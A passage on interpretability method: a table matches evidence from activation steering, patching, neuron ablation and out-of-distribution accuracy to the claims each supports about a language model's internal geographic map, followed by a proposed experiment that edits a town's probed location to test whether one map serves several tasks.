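| A push shifts answers by a predictable amount, including answers that don't name the property | Position along the direction affects the answer in the way the map or tree predicts |
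| Substituting one item's position gives that item's answers and leaves its other properties alone | The model reads this property from this layer and token |
| Fixing one neuron changes answers, unlike fixing random neurons | The neuron can influence the answer, though it may do other things too |
| Many separate answers form one consistent map | The model behaves as if it had a map, in whatever form |
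| Answers remain accurate in regions left out of training | The model has learned a pattern that extends beyond the examples |

A researcher could test whether the model uses one map for several tasks by editing its activations so that the probe places a town somewhere else, then asking for the town's distance from the capital, its nearest large city and the direction of the coast. If all the answers changed to fit the new location, the model would be using the map that the probe reads. This test would connect the claims about behaviour, which don't locate a map in the activations, to the claims about directions, which don't show that one map serves every task.
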